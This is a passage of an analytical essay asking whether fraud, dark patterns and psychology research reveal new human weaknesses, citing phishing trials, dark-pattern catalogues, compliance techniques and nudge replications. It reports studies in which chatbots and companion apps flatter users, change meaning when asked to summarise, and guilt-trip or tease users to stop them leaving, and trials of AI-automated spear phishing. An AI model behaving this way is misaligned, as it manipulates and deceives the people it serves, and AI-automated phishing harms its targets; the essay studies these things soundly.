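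This test is easier to pass than it looks. "Need and greed" covers hunger, sexual desire, illness and looming bankruptcy, and it would be hard to invent a fraud that fits none of the seven principles. The list also comes from tricks that worked on British television. Two other lists largely agree with it, which is some reassurance. The psychologist Robert Cialdini based his on undercover work among salespeople, and Lea and colleagues based theirs on postal scams and interviews with victims. Merged, the three lists contain only nine principles. But the later researchers could have read Cialdini, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were known to be independent.

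The entries that do not fit the seven principles neatly are more informative. Repeated login prompts work by wearing people down, which none of the principles describes. But nagging is an old tactic, so this entry shows that the list is incomplete, not that a new weakness has been discovered.

It is less clear whether ClickFix exploits an old weakness or a new one. Real websites and helpdesks have taught people to follow technical steps they do not understand, a habit nobody had before computers. The weakness is old if described broadly as obedience to instructions, but about 30 years old if described narrowly as this habit. The narrow description is more useful to a swindler, who can use it to predict which instructions people will follow without thinking.

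The deepfake call is the best candidate for a new weakness, though part of it is very old. In three-card monte, a street game that Stajano and Wilson describe, the other players who bet eagerly are all accomplices, and the Arup employee was in a similar position. But the employee also had to believe the faces and voices. Until recently, it was sensible to assume that someone who looked and sounded exactly like a colleague was that colleague. This trust became a weakness once software could copy faces and voices. New weaknesses can therefore appear without any change in human nature, whenever technology makes a reliable sign easy to forge.

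### How soon fraud follows a new channel

If swindlers are finding exploits faster, the time between a channel's mass adoption and its first large frauds should be shrinking. *Who's Who* began to print fuller biographies in 1897, but the letters in the police files that clearly draw on it date from the 1930s and 1940s. This suggests a gap of more than 30 years, though earlier letters may have been thrown away.

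AOL passed a million subscribers in 1994, the same year that hackers began stealing passwords there, and they automated the thefts within months. Rekouche adds that many of their targets had been online for only a few minutes.

Later gaps were no shorter. Text messaging became popular around 2000, and phishing by text had appeared by 2005. Video calls became routine in 2020, four years before the Arup fraud, though the swindlers were probably waiting for better deepfakes rather than for wider use of video calls. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023, two months after its launch. The FBI recorded $893 million in losses from AI-related fraud in 2025, but it did not publish a comparable figure for earlier years, so that gap was at most three years.

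The gap has probably shrunk since the days of handwritten letters, but there is no clear trend after 1994. Its length depends heavily on what counts as a large fraud, since the theft of thousands of AOL passwords may have cost their owners less than one fraudulent video call cost Arup. The gap also had little room to shrink further once swindlers could reach people during their first minutes online.

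### Why rising losses do not show faster discovery

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, in which people reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). In 2015, it received 288,012 complaints, with reported losses of about $1 billion. This roughly twentyfold rise in losses does not necessarily mean that swindlers have become much more inventive.

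Reported losses are the product of four numbers: how many people swindlers approach, what share of them pay, how much each victim pays, and what share of the losses people report. Any of these can rise even if swindlers keep using the same scripts. In the FBI's figures, complaints rose by a factor of about 3.5 between 2015 and 2025, and the average loss per complaint rose from less than $4,000 to $20,699.

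Two similar increases in fraud losses can also have different causes. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Total losses rose by 25%, to $12.5 billion, because there were about 41% more victims, although the average victim lost about 11% less than the year before. In 2025 losses rose by about 25% again, to a record of nearly $16 billion, and The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that an FTC official pointed to a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more.

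Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from 298,878 in 2023, when AI chatbots were new, to 191,561 in 2025. Among people aged 60 and over, however, they rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A seventeenfold rise during an overall decline looks more like a change in how people report phishing or how the FBI records it than a change in whom phishers target.

Most losses never reach the police. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true total for 2025 at about seven times the FBI's figure. If that is roughly right, a campaign that persuaded one more victim in seven to complain could double the reported losses without any increase in fraud.

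The official categories don't help much in counting techniques either. The only crime type the FBI added to its yearly comparison in 2025 was charity fraud, which is not new. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the largest source of losses, cost Americans $7.2 billion and relies partly on an old trick. The swindlers show victims fake profits on a fake trading platform. When the victims try to withdraw the money, the swindlers tell them they must first pay taxes and fees. The chaplain made the same demand of Paul Webb, although the FBI lists advance-fee fraud separately, at $156 million.

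AI-related complaints account for only about 4% of the recorded losses in 2025, and about 1% of losses from business email compromise ($30 million of $3.05 billion). These shares are probably too low, because victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote a message. Still, most of the recorded growth comes from complaints in which nobody identified AI.

### What training changes

The best evidence on phishing suggests that people learn very little about how to resist an exploit, even once it is famous. If they learned more, swindlers would have to keep finding new ones. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent in 2023 to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The organization randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Four groups saw some form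 of training whenever they clicked on a bad link, and the control group saw only an error page.

The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. One reason the effect was so small is that people ignored the lesson. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory yearly security course made no detectable difference. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

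The choice of message mattered far more than the training did. A notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of its recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An email about enrolling for benefits fooled only 7.6%, even though its topic was similar to that of the vacation notice.

In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month more than half (56%) had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each email, the figure would have been about 65%, so some people are more careful than others, but not by much. A software company can fix a known flaw with an update, but phishing still works on most people after 30 years of warnings. Swindlers therefore have little need to look for new weaknesses, so a lack of new ones in the fraud record is weak evidence that none remain.

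### Trials of AI-written phishing

AI systems could change fraud by discovering new exploits or by making known ones cheaper to use, and trials so far have mostly tested whether they do the latter. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and sent them one of four kinds of phishing message. Of the people sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails from an automated AI tool that searched the web for information about each person, and 56% for AI emails with some human editing. But each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts.

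*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 7,741 recipients at a university. Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 3.9%, whether a person or an AI model wrote them. The rate was 10.0% for emails personalized by AI and 24.2% for emails personalized by people.

The two trials got different results on whether AI matches human writers, but they tested different AI setups. The larger trial used freely available models, run on the researchers' own computers, that started from an email address and read only the first five search results. The tool in the smaller trial used stronger commercial models and also had each person's employer or university and field of work. Those commercial models date from 2024, so both results probably understate what current systems can do.

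Even the weaker AI emails could be more profitable than human ones. They cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click at a 10% click rate. If a human writer earns $15 an hour and needs 20 minutes per email, each email costs $5 and each click about $21, even though recipients click on them more than twice as often. The swindler in Mexico City made a similar trade-off when he gave up Ramos's elaborate stories and bought a typewriter.

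Other studies find that AI can write believable phishing emails. In a trial with about 9,000 university employees, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found that AI-written messages that seemed to come from inside the organization worked at least as well as human-written ones. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), AI drew on people's public social media posts, and readers were less suspicious of the more personal emails. Francia and colleagues tested four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each increase in level raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the first level to the last. The participants knew they were judging fake emails, so their answers are better evidence of what seems credible than of how they would respond to a real phishing email.

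None of these results requires a new weakness. Heiding and colleagues say that phishing still exploits the weaknesses researchers identified nearly two decades ago. But nobody in these trials asked the AI to look for others, and in the smaller trial it was guided by templates that human experts had written. The tool used in that trial can also record who clicks and adjust its messages accordingly, which is a simple form of search. At the hospital, switching from the password notice to the vacation notice raised the click rate seventeenfold, which suggests how much such a search could gain without discovering anything new about people.

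## Catalogues of dark patterns and what their growth shows

Catalogues of dark patterns look more like a discovery curve than fraud records do, because their compilers try to name every distinct type. The published totals rose from 12 types to 84, then fell to 69 and 68. These changes come mostly from how researchers count, and much less from new designs.

### From 12 types to 84

The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern". His website, darkpatterns.org, opened in August 2010 to name and shame deceptive designs and the companies that used them, according to List Apart's *Dark Patterns*. Lewis and Vassileva (2024) note in *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* that Brignull worked from personal observation and reports, without a documented method. One of his best-known types is the *roach motel*, a service that is easy to join and hard to leave.

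Later papers disagree about the length of this first list. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (Yada, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives it as 12 types and *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) as 16, though both date it to 2010. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) explains that Brignull completed the set of 12 only in 2018, when he added *confirmshaming*, which makes people feel bad about declining an offer ("No thanks, I hate saving money"), and that the website moved to 16 types in 2023. Dating all 16 to 2010 would place several of them up to 13 years too early.

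Other researchers built lists for their own fields. In 2010 Conti and Sobiesk published 11 categories of malicious interface, after 22 undergraduates had collected examples for a year and about 75 people at a hacker conference had contributed. Zagal and colleagues described seven patterns in video games in 2013. Bösch and colleagues took established designs for protecting privacy and worked out the opposite of each, so they deduced some of their entries rather than observing them first.

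In 2018 a team led by the design researcher Colin Gray spent two months gathering examples online and sorted them into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. The collection was no smaller than Brignull's, but its categories were broader. Obstruction alone covers the roach motel and two of his other types.

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, replaced hand-picked examples with a systematic search. Their software visited about 11,000 shopping websites, put products in the cart and went to the checkout. It then grouped similar pieces of text from about 53,000 product pages. The researchers inspected the groups and found 15 types of dark pattern in seven categories.

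The figure of 84 comes from a table in Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar's *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), which lists the entries of 11 catalogues without merging them. "Forced action" appears three times and six other names appear twice, so counting each name once leaves 76. Some of the 76 are the same design under different names. For example, the French data-protection agency lists "bait and change" and "camouflaged advertising", which closely match Brignull's "bait and switch" and "disguised ads".

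### Why the totals fell again

Two years later, *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (Mildner, Freye and colleagues, 2023) reported 69 types from eight works. The count fell because the sources changed, not because any designs had disappeared. The paper left out three of the 11 catalogues (two reports by official bodies and a paper on cute robots), which removed 24 entries, and used longer versions of three other lists, which added nine. In the same year, a team with some of the same members counted 80 types in the same review, after leaving out the same two official reports.

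Merging existing catalogues also produces different totals. Gray and Santos's team combined 262 entries from academic, practitioner and official lists into 65, made up of five broad strategies, 25 approaches and 35 specific designs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, narrowed 904 search results to 87 papers, added 26 by following references, and extracted 68 types from the 113. The two totals are not directly comparable, because only the 65 includes headings. The 68 types are all at the lowest level, and 24 of them are missing from the team's list.

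Account deletion shows how much these choices affect the count. Suppose an app has no delete button, sends users who look for one to a broken link, and then makes them wait 30 days before it erases their data. Brignull would probably have classed all of this as one type, the roach motel. Li and colleagues list immortal accounts, dead ends and forced grace periods separately, so they would count three. They also generally avoided merging types that existing detection software treats separately, which is practical for programmers but has nothing to do with human psychology.

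Official bodies have a different reason to split types. Deceptive Patterns' *Part 3* notes that some compilers build their lists around their own jurisdiction's laws. The European Data Protection Board published an entirely new set of names for designs in social media, but Gray and colleagues could match most of them to known types. India's 2023 guidelines name 13 prohibited practices, most of which were also already known.

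### Signs of saturation

Lewis and Vassileva describe the literature as an "endless cycle of splitting and joining" that has reached saturation. Other catalogues provide some support for the claim of saturation. When Gray and colleagues updated their collection in 2023, they found no new type of dark pattern in the last 17 entries. Li and colleagues added 37 papers to an earlier version of their study and found only four new types.

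Both results are weaker than they look. Sixteen of the 17 late entries came from Brignull's revised website, which included several strategies from the 2018 list, so repeats were likely. Many of the 37 papers may have been about detecting or regulating known designs, and such papers rarely identify new types. Lewis and Vassileva also excluded many patterns reported in a study of live-stream shopping because they concerned the sellers' behavior more than the interface, and leaving out unusual material makes a curve look flatter.

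Researchers who enter a new domain still report new types. Mildner, Savino and colleagues (2023), in *About Engaging and Governing Strategies*, asked six experts to record themselves using Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter. The 16 hours of recordings contained 44 of the 80 known types and five that the team described as new. This one study of four apps added more types than 37 papers had. But one of the five, "labyrinthine navigation", is hard to tell apart from the European board's "privacy maze", so part of the increase may come from splitting existing types again.

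For websites and phone apps, the list of known dark patterns seems to be growing more slowly. Gray and colleagues found that the names of patterns had largely stabilized over about five years, and that most changes were in patterns specific to one domain. The newest work also focuses more on organizing known patterns than on adding new ones. *The Dark Patterns Knowledge Stack* (Gray, 2026) proposes a way to combine evidence about known practices with their legal and social context.

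### Whether recent additions use new weaknesses

An entry marked as new may be new only to the catalogue. Li and colleagues mark infinite scroll and pull-to-refresh as additions, but designers introduced both before 2010. They also mark "playing by appointment", in which a game makes people return at set times, as an addition, although Zagal and colleagues described it in 2013.

The table takes six entries that various catalogues have added since 2019 and compares each with something older.

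| Entry | Older counterpart | Weakness used | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cute robots | babies and puppies in advertisements | lowered guard toward cute things | channel |
| Pressure from familiar characters | cartoon figures on cereal boxes | attachment to characters | channel |
| Labyrinthine navigation | long claim forms | giving up when a task takes effort | channel |
| Fear of missing out | closing-down sales | valuing what seems scarce | channel |
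| Countdown before an ad can be closed | television commercials | none needed | channel |
| Small or moving close button | small print | imprecise tapping | technique |

The close button is the most likely of the six to exploit a new weakness. Advertisers couldn't use a slip of the finger by letter or telephone, but on touchscreens they get clicks from people who miss the button. But this is a limit of the hand more than of judgment, attention or motivation, so it barely counts as a weakness in the sense used here. The other five rely on tendencies that advertisers and officials used long before apps, or on no weakness at all.

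Mathur and colleagues' list also contains more techniques than weaknesses. They link 12 of their 15 types of dark pattern to only six known biases, and five of the 12 rely on scarcity bias, the tendency to value things more when they seem scarce. They name no bias for the other three types, which are hidden subscriptions, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and forced enrollment. A hard-to-cancel subscription can work even on a customer who reasons perfectly, because the site may have no cancel button.

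The count of six weaknesses is incomplete, since it leaves out people's fondness for cute robots. Still, the catalogues added dozens of designs after 2010 but no weakness that was clearly unknown before.

### How well the designs work

Catalogues record designs that researchers object to, whether or not anyone has shown that they change behavior. The best-known test of whether they do is *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a data-protection plan of doubtful value. In the control group, which saw a plain choice to accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. When a mild version labeled acceptance as recommended and made people who declined give a reason, 25.8% accepted. The aggressive version added several more screens with forced waits and a confusing final question, which raised acceptance to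 41.9%.

The mild design more than doubled acceptance, and the aggressive one nearly quadrupled it. The aggressive design also made people angry, while the mild one did not cause a comparable backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore do better with the mild design, even though it persuades fewer people at first.

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Shaming language and claims about other customers had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act immediately had no detectable effect.

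This is a problem for the catalogues, because Mathur and colleagues found urgency and scarcity most often. Low-stock messages and countdown timers made up 1,025 of their 1,818 examples, while trick questions accounted for nine and hidden costs for five. The mismatch has two likely explanations. The software read only text, so it could easily spot a timer but miss a visual trick. A shopper who already wants a coat may also respond to a deadline that means nothing to someone offered an unwanted data plan. Until someone tests timers on real shoppers, it is unclear whether one of the most common patterns in the crawl is an exploit.

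There is strong evidence from real purchases that hidden costs increase spending. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on the ticket website StubHub. Customers who did not see the fees until checkout spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to complete a purchase than customers who saw the fees from the start.

Design also has a large effect on whether people accept cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. Nouwens and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen of a consent notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 40 people took part, so the true effect could be quite different, but the direction is unsurprising because refusing takes more clicks than agreeing when the button is missing.

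### How common the designs are

Audits have produced very different estimates of how many websites and apps use dark patterns. Mathur and colleagues found them on 1,254 shopping websites, about 11% of those they examined. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* summarizes other audits. One found dark patterns in more than half of the cookie notices on popular European websites, another in over 95% of popular Android apps, and a third in 297 of 300 consent notices on news sites.

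The studies used different methods, so these figures do not show that apps are nine times as manipulative as shops. People examined the apps and news sites by hand and could notice colors, layout and missing options. Software checked only the text on a sample of pages from the shopping sites, so that figure is a lower bound. A broad category such as interface interference also includes almost any app that makes one button brighter than another.

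The crawl does show how designs spread without each shop having to invent them. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, and two of these openly advertised features for deceptive messages. Of the 393 countdown timers, 157 were fake because the clock restarted or the offer stayed open after time ran out. A shop owner could install such a timer without knowing any psychology, much as AOHell's users could steal passwords without writing the script.

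### Chatbots as the newest domain

Catalogues of dark patterns have also been extended to chatbots, which have few buttons and work mostly through conversation. For *DarkBench* (2025), Kran and colleagues sent 660 prompts to 14 language models and used other models to judge the replies. They looked for six patterns: favoring the developer's own products, encouraging attachment, flattering the user's opinions, claiming human qualities, producing harmful content, and "sneaking". On average, 48% of the replies contained the pattern being tested, ranging from 13% for flattery to 79% for sneaking.

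In this test, sneaking means changing the meaning of a text when the user asks only for a summary or a rewording. In the 2018 list, it means hiding or delaying information that the user would want. A merged catalogue could count these two designs as one and be too short, whereas giving an existing design a new name makes a catalogue too long. The benchmark measures how often models produce certain kinds of reply, not how those replies affect people, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Its results therefore add candidates to the list of exploits but do not confirm any.

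In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. The apps responded to roughly two in five goodbyes with an emotional tactic. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret or a photo, and some ignored the goodbye. One of the six, the wellness app Flourish, used none of these tactics, so the technology does not make them unavoidable.

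The researchers then reproduced the tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people sent up to 14 times as many messages in response to the most effective tactic as they did to a neutral reply. The multiple is so large partly because few people write anything after a neutral reply. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. Some people stayed only to argue or to explain politely that they had to go.

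Guilt and curiosity are old weaknesses that hosts have long used to keep guests from leaving. Software that does this is newer, because earlier programs could not notice a goodbye and improvise a reply. The tactics may also drive users away, since in a further experiment they made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the language was needy or controlling. The experiments measured extra minutes of conversation, so they don't show whether the apps gain or lose users over months.

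### How designs wear out

Some techniques become less effective as people get used to them. When the online magazine *HotWired* ran some of the first banner advertisements in October 1994, about 44% of the people who saw one of them reportedly clicked on it. Typical rates are now around 0.1% or lower. Part of the fall is because banners are no longer new and far more advertisements now compete for attention, but people have also learned where banners appear and hardly look there.

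Habituation works best against designs that need to attract attention. It helps much less against obstruction, because knowing that a company hides its cancellation page does not make the page easier to find. For *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps*, Taneja, Tripathy and Rangaswamy (2026) interviewed 16 students who used apps that promise groceries in as little as ten minutes. The students recognized manipulative designs but often gave in because they were in a hurry and the service was convenient. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own networks, but the result resembles the failure of phishing training, in that recognizing a trick was not enough to resist it.

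Regulators can remove a design that users cannot avoid. The Fortnite developer Epic Games paid $245 million over designs that encouraged purchases. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made canceling difficult. The settlement required a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. But it binds only Amazon, and two months earlier a federal appeals court had struck down an FTC rule that would have required easy cancellation across the economy.

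The European Union has a more general ban in its Digital Services Act, which prohibits online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate users. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the act, partly because anyone could buy the blue check mark that had once shown a verified identity. It had been sensible to trust the check mark until it became easy to obtain, just as it was sensible to trust a face on a video call before deepfakes.

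Companies can also respond to a ban by switching to another known design. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to cookies. Many websites then made cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and in January 2022 the French data-protection agency fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for doing so. In 2023 Meta began asking Europeans to accept personalized advertising or pay for a subscription, and the European Commission fined it €200 million for this in April 2025. The three designs rely on inertia, dislike of effort and reluctance to pay, respectively, so companies could keep replacing banned designs without finding a new weakness.

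## Biases and influence techniques in laboratory psychology

Psychologists publish the dates and methods of their discoveries and sometimes repeat each other's experiments, so their record can be corrected for discoveries that turned out to be wrong. This is hard to do with fraud records or catalogues of dark patterns.

### Named biases by decade

Timelines Wiki lists 133 events in the history of research on cognitive biases. Excluding books, prizes, research methods and repeated findings, it lists 79 distinct biases that first appear between 1950 and 2013. Some are of no use to a manipulator, such as the suffix effect, in which people remember the end of a spoken list less well when an irrelevant word follows it. The table omits biases when it is hard to see how anyone could benefit from them at another person's expense. Other people applying this test would probably disagree about a few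 entries in each decade.

| Decade | Biases listed | Removed | Left | Left, with corrected dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4 | none | 4 | 3 |
| 1960s | 14 | telescoping effect, law of the instrument, Pygmalion effect, suffix effect | 10 | 12 |
| 1970s | 17 | next-in-line effect, moral luck, actor–observer asymmetry | 14 | 14 |
| 1980s | 16 | trait ascription bias, curse of knowledge | 14 | 15 |
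| 1990s | 11 | satisfaction of search, naïve cynicism | 9 | 9 |
| 2000s | 10 | attribute substitution, recency illusion | 8 | 6 |
| 2010s | 7 | information bias, Google effect, look-elsewhere effect | 4 | 3 |

The last column moves seven biases to the decade of the original work. The timeline dates the bystander effect, people's tendency not to help when others are present, to 2002, but John Darley and Bibb Latané published their classic experiment on it in 1968. It dates courtesy bias, the reluctance to give an interviewer bad news, to the 1983 reprint of a 1963 article. Richard Thaler named the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own, in 1980, not 1990. The timeline dates illusory superiority to 1991, but Ola Svenson reported in 1981 that most drivers think they drive better than average. The other three are the Barnum effect (1949), naïve realism (1996) and the availability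 cascade (1999).

All seven corrections move a bias to an earlier decade, so they make the recent decline steeper. But after 2013 the timeline lists only books, although psychologists kept finding biases. In 2021, for instance, Adams, Converse and colleagues showed in *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes* that people asked to improve something tend to add to it and overlook the option of taking something away. The timeline also leaves out some famous older biases, such as the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind).

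Search effort almost certainly did not fall with the count of new entries. According to the timeline, Google Scholar had 320 mentions of anchoring bias for 1985 and 12,500 for 2018. Much of that growth came from people applying a known bias to new subjects rather than looking for unknown ones. Still, the field had far more researchers in the 2000s than in the 1970s, and they added less than half as many entries to the list.

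### Where the figure of 188 biases comes from

Articles about human irrationality often say that there are 188 cognitive biases, a number that comes from a poster. In September 2016 the writer Buster Benson copied the 175 biases on Wikipedia's list into a spreadsheet. By his account, quoted in Skeptical Science's *Cognitive Bias*, he removed the duplicates and grouped similar entries until he had about 20 mental strategies.

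The poster kept the ungrouped names. Its data file, which jm3 published in *Cognitive Bias Codex*, has 189 entries but only 188 different names, because negativity bias appears twice. Visual Capitalist's *Every Single Cognitive Bias in One Infographic* spread the poster in 2017, calling its entries the "188 known confirmation biases in existence". Timelines Wiki takes its figure from that page.

At least six pairs of names on the poster mean the same or nearly the same thing, including the Forer effect and the Barnum effect. Other names, such as Murphy's law and Occam's razor, are not biases. Benson's later page, *cognitive biases*, sorts more than 200 biases into 13 strategies. As with dark patterns, the number of names kept growing, and the number of groups depended on who sorted them.

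### Compliance techniques

Social psychologists have also tested ways of getting people to agree to a request. These compliance techniques are easier to date than biases because each has a first published experiment.

| Technique | First experiment | What the persuader does | Weakness it probably uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | 1966 | asks for something small first | wish to be consistent |
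| Door-in-the-face | 1975 | asks for something huge, then for less | returning a concession |
| Even a penny helps | 1976 | says the smallest gift is welcome | embarrassment at refusing |
| Low-ball | 1978 | reveals the full cost after a person agrees | sticking to a commitment |
| That's-not-all | 1986 | improves an offer before a person answers | returning a favor |
| Foot-in-the-mouth | 1990 | asks how a person is, then asks for help | wish to be consistent |
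| Pique | 1994 | asks for an odd sum, such as 37 cents | curiosity |
| Fear-then-relief | 1998 | frightens a person, then removes the threat | distraction |
| Disrupt-then-reframe | 1999 | says something confusing, then gives a simple reason | distraction |
| But-you-are-free | 2000 | adds that a person is free to refuse | dislike of pressure |
| Dump-and-chase | 2009 | keeps asking why not after a refusal | giving in to persistence |

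Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the foot-in-the-door technique on housewives in Palo Alto, California, and published the results in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). A caller from a made-up consumer group asked each woman a few questions about the soap she used. Three days later he called again and asked her to let five or six men spend two hours going through her cupboards and listing her household products. Of these women, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of the women who heard only the large request.

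In 1975, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tested whether people are more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a large one. They first asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years, and everyone refused. They then asked the students to take a group of the offenders on a single two-hour trip to the zoo, and half agreed. Only 17% agreed when the zoo trip was the first request. In a third group, the researchers described the two-year commitment but asked only for the zoo trip, and 25% agreed. The contrast between the two requests therefore explains little of the effect, which depends on the persuader making the large request, being refused and then asking for less.

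These experiments had only 36 and 24 people per group, so their percentages are unreliable. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon combined the studies of both techniques in 1984 and found small average effects. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the zoo experiment with a larger sample in 2021 and again found that more people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one.

Salespeople used many of these techniques before psychologists did. Cialdini's team took the low-ball from car dealers, who offered a very good price, waited until the customer had decided to buy, and then found a reason to raise the price. Television advertisers were saying "that's not all" long before 1986. The weaknesses in the table are mostly familiar too. Distraction is on Stajano and Wilson's list of principles that swindlers use. The London shopkeeper Paul Webb received several friendly letters before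 the "chaplain" asked him for £59. Disrupt-then-reframe is one of the more original entries. In the first experiment, door-to-door sellers gave the price of a packet of cards as "300 pennies", paused, said that this was three dollars, and added that it was a bargain. They sold to about twice as many households as sellers who gave the price normally.

### Effects that failed in large replications

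*Social priming* is the idea that a subtle reminder can change what people do without their noticing. In a 1996 experiment, students who had rearranged sentences containing words such as "Florida" and "wrinkle" walked more slowly down a corridor afterwards, supposedly because the words made them think of old age. If priming worked this well, anyone could influence people's behavior by showing them a few words. *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment, using infrared sensors to time the walk, and found a slowdown only when the experimenters expected one.

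Priming also fared poorly in larger tests. In an experiment published in 1998, people who first imagined a professor scored about 13 percentage points higher on trivia questions than people who imagined a football hooligan. When 23 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,493 people in 2018, the difference was 0.14 percentage points.

*Ego depletion* is the claim that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and his colleagues put hungry students in a room with fresh chocolate cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. Those students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students allowed to eat the cookies kept trying for about 19. A 2010 review combined 198 tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Later, 23 laboratories tested the idea with one shared experiment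 on 2,141 people and found an average effect of 0.04. A second project, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, found 0.06.

Tired people may still be easier to persuade, since the laboratory tasks in both projects lasted only minutes, whereas criminals can exhaust someone over hours by sending login prompts all night. But the short-lived depletion that Baumeister described would have been a useful exploit, because a salesman could have induced it by having a customer fill in a tedious form. Anyone counting weaknesses in 2010 would have included both depletion and social priming.

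The classic biases have held up much better. The Many Labs project (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 groups. Anchoring (shifting an estimate toward a number one has just heard), framing and sunk costs all replicated, and the two clear failures were both priming effects. In 2020 Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the choices behind Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of loss aversion, and found most of the original patterns again. Failed replications therefore discredit some famous findings from the 1990s but few of the biases in the table.

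### Nudges in journals and in government

Many biases are real in the laboratory but too weak to matter much in daily life. The largest body of evidence on this concerns *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or prices. Typical examples are reminders, simpler letters and messages about what the neighbors do. Most nudges aim to help people, but a company could use the same methods against its customers.

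DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudges published in academic journals with those run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The 74 journal nudges raised the share of people taking the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The units' 243 nudges, tested on more than 23 million people, raised it by 1.4 points. The units had kept a record of every trial, including those that did not work, so selective publication did not affect their average.

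Small samples explain how the journals' estimates could be so far off. Their typical nudge went to 484 people, and a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. Its estimate must exceed roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant result in the expected direction is at least three times too large. The nudge units typically sent each version to about 10,000 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.8 points.

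This would do little harm if journals published every trial. But DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result was about a tenth as likely to be written up and published as a trial with one. Correcting for this reduced the academic average to 3.2 points, with a wide margin of error. In the working paper, publication bias could account for the whole gap between the academic and government trials. In the 2022 published version, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, since academics more often met people in person and governments mostly sent letters and emails.

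*Scaling Nudges* (2025) adds two explanations, based on 123 trials and two large experiments with vaccination messages. Nudges worked less well on people with little motivation to begin with, and they looked more effective when researchers measured the outcome narrowly. For example, a text message may fill appointments at one pharmacy with people who would otherwise have gone to another.

### The dispute over the average nudge

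A much larger review by Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 440 results and estimated the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations. Within months, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages over several models of how journals select results. The estimate fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

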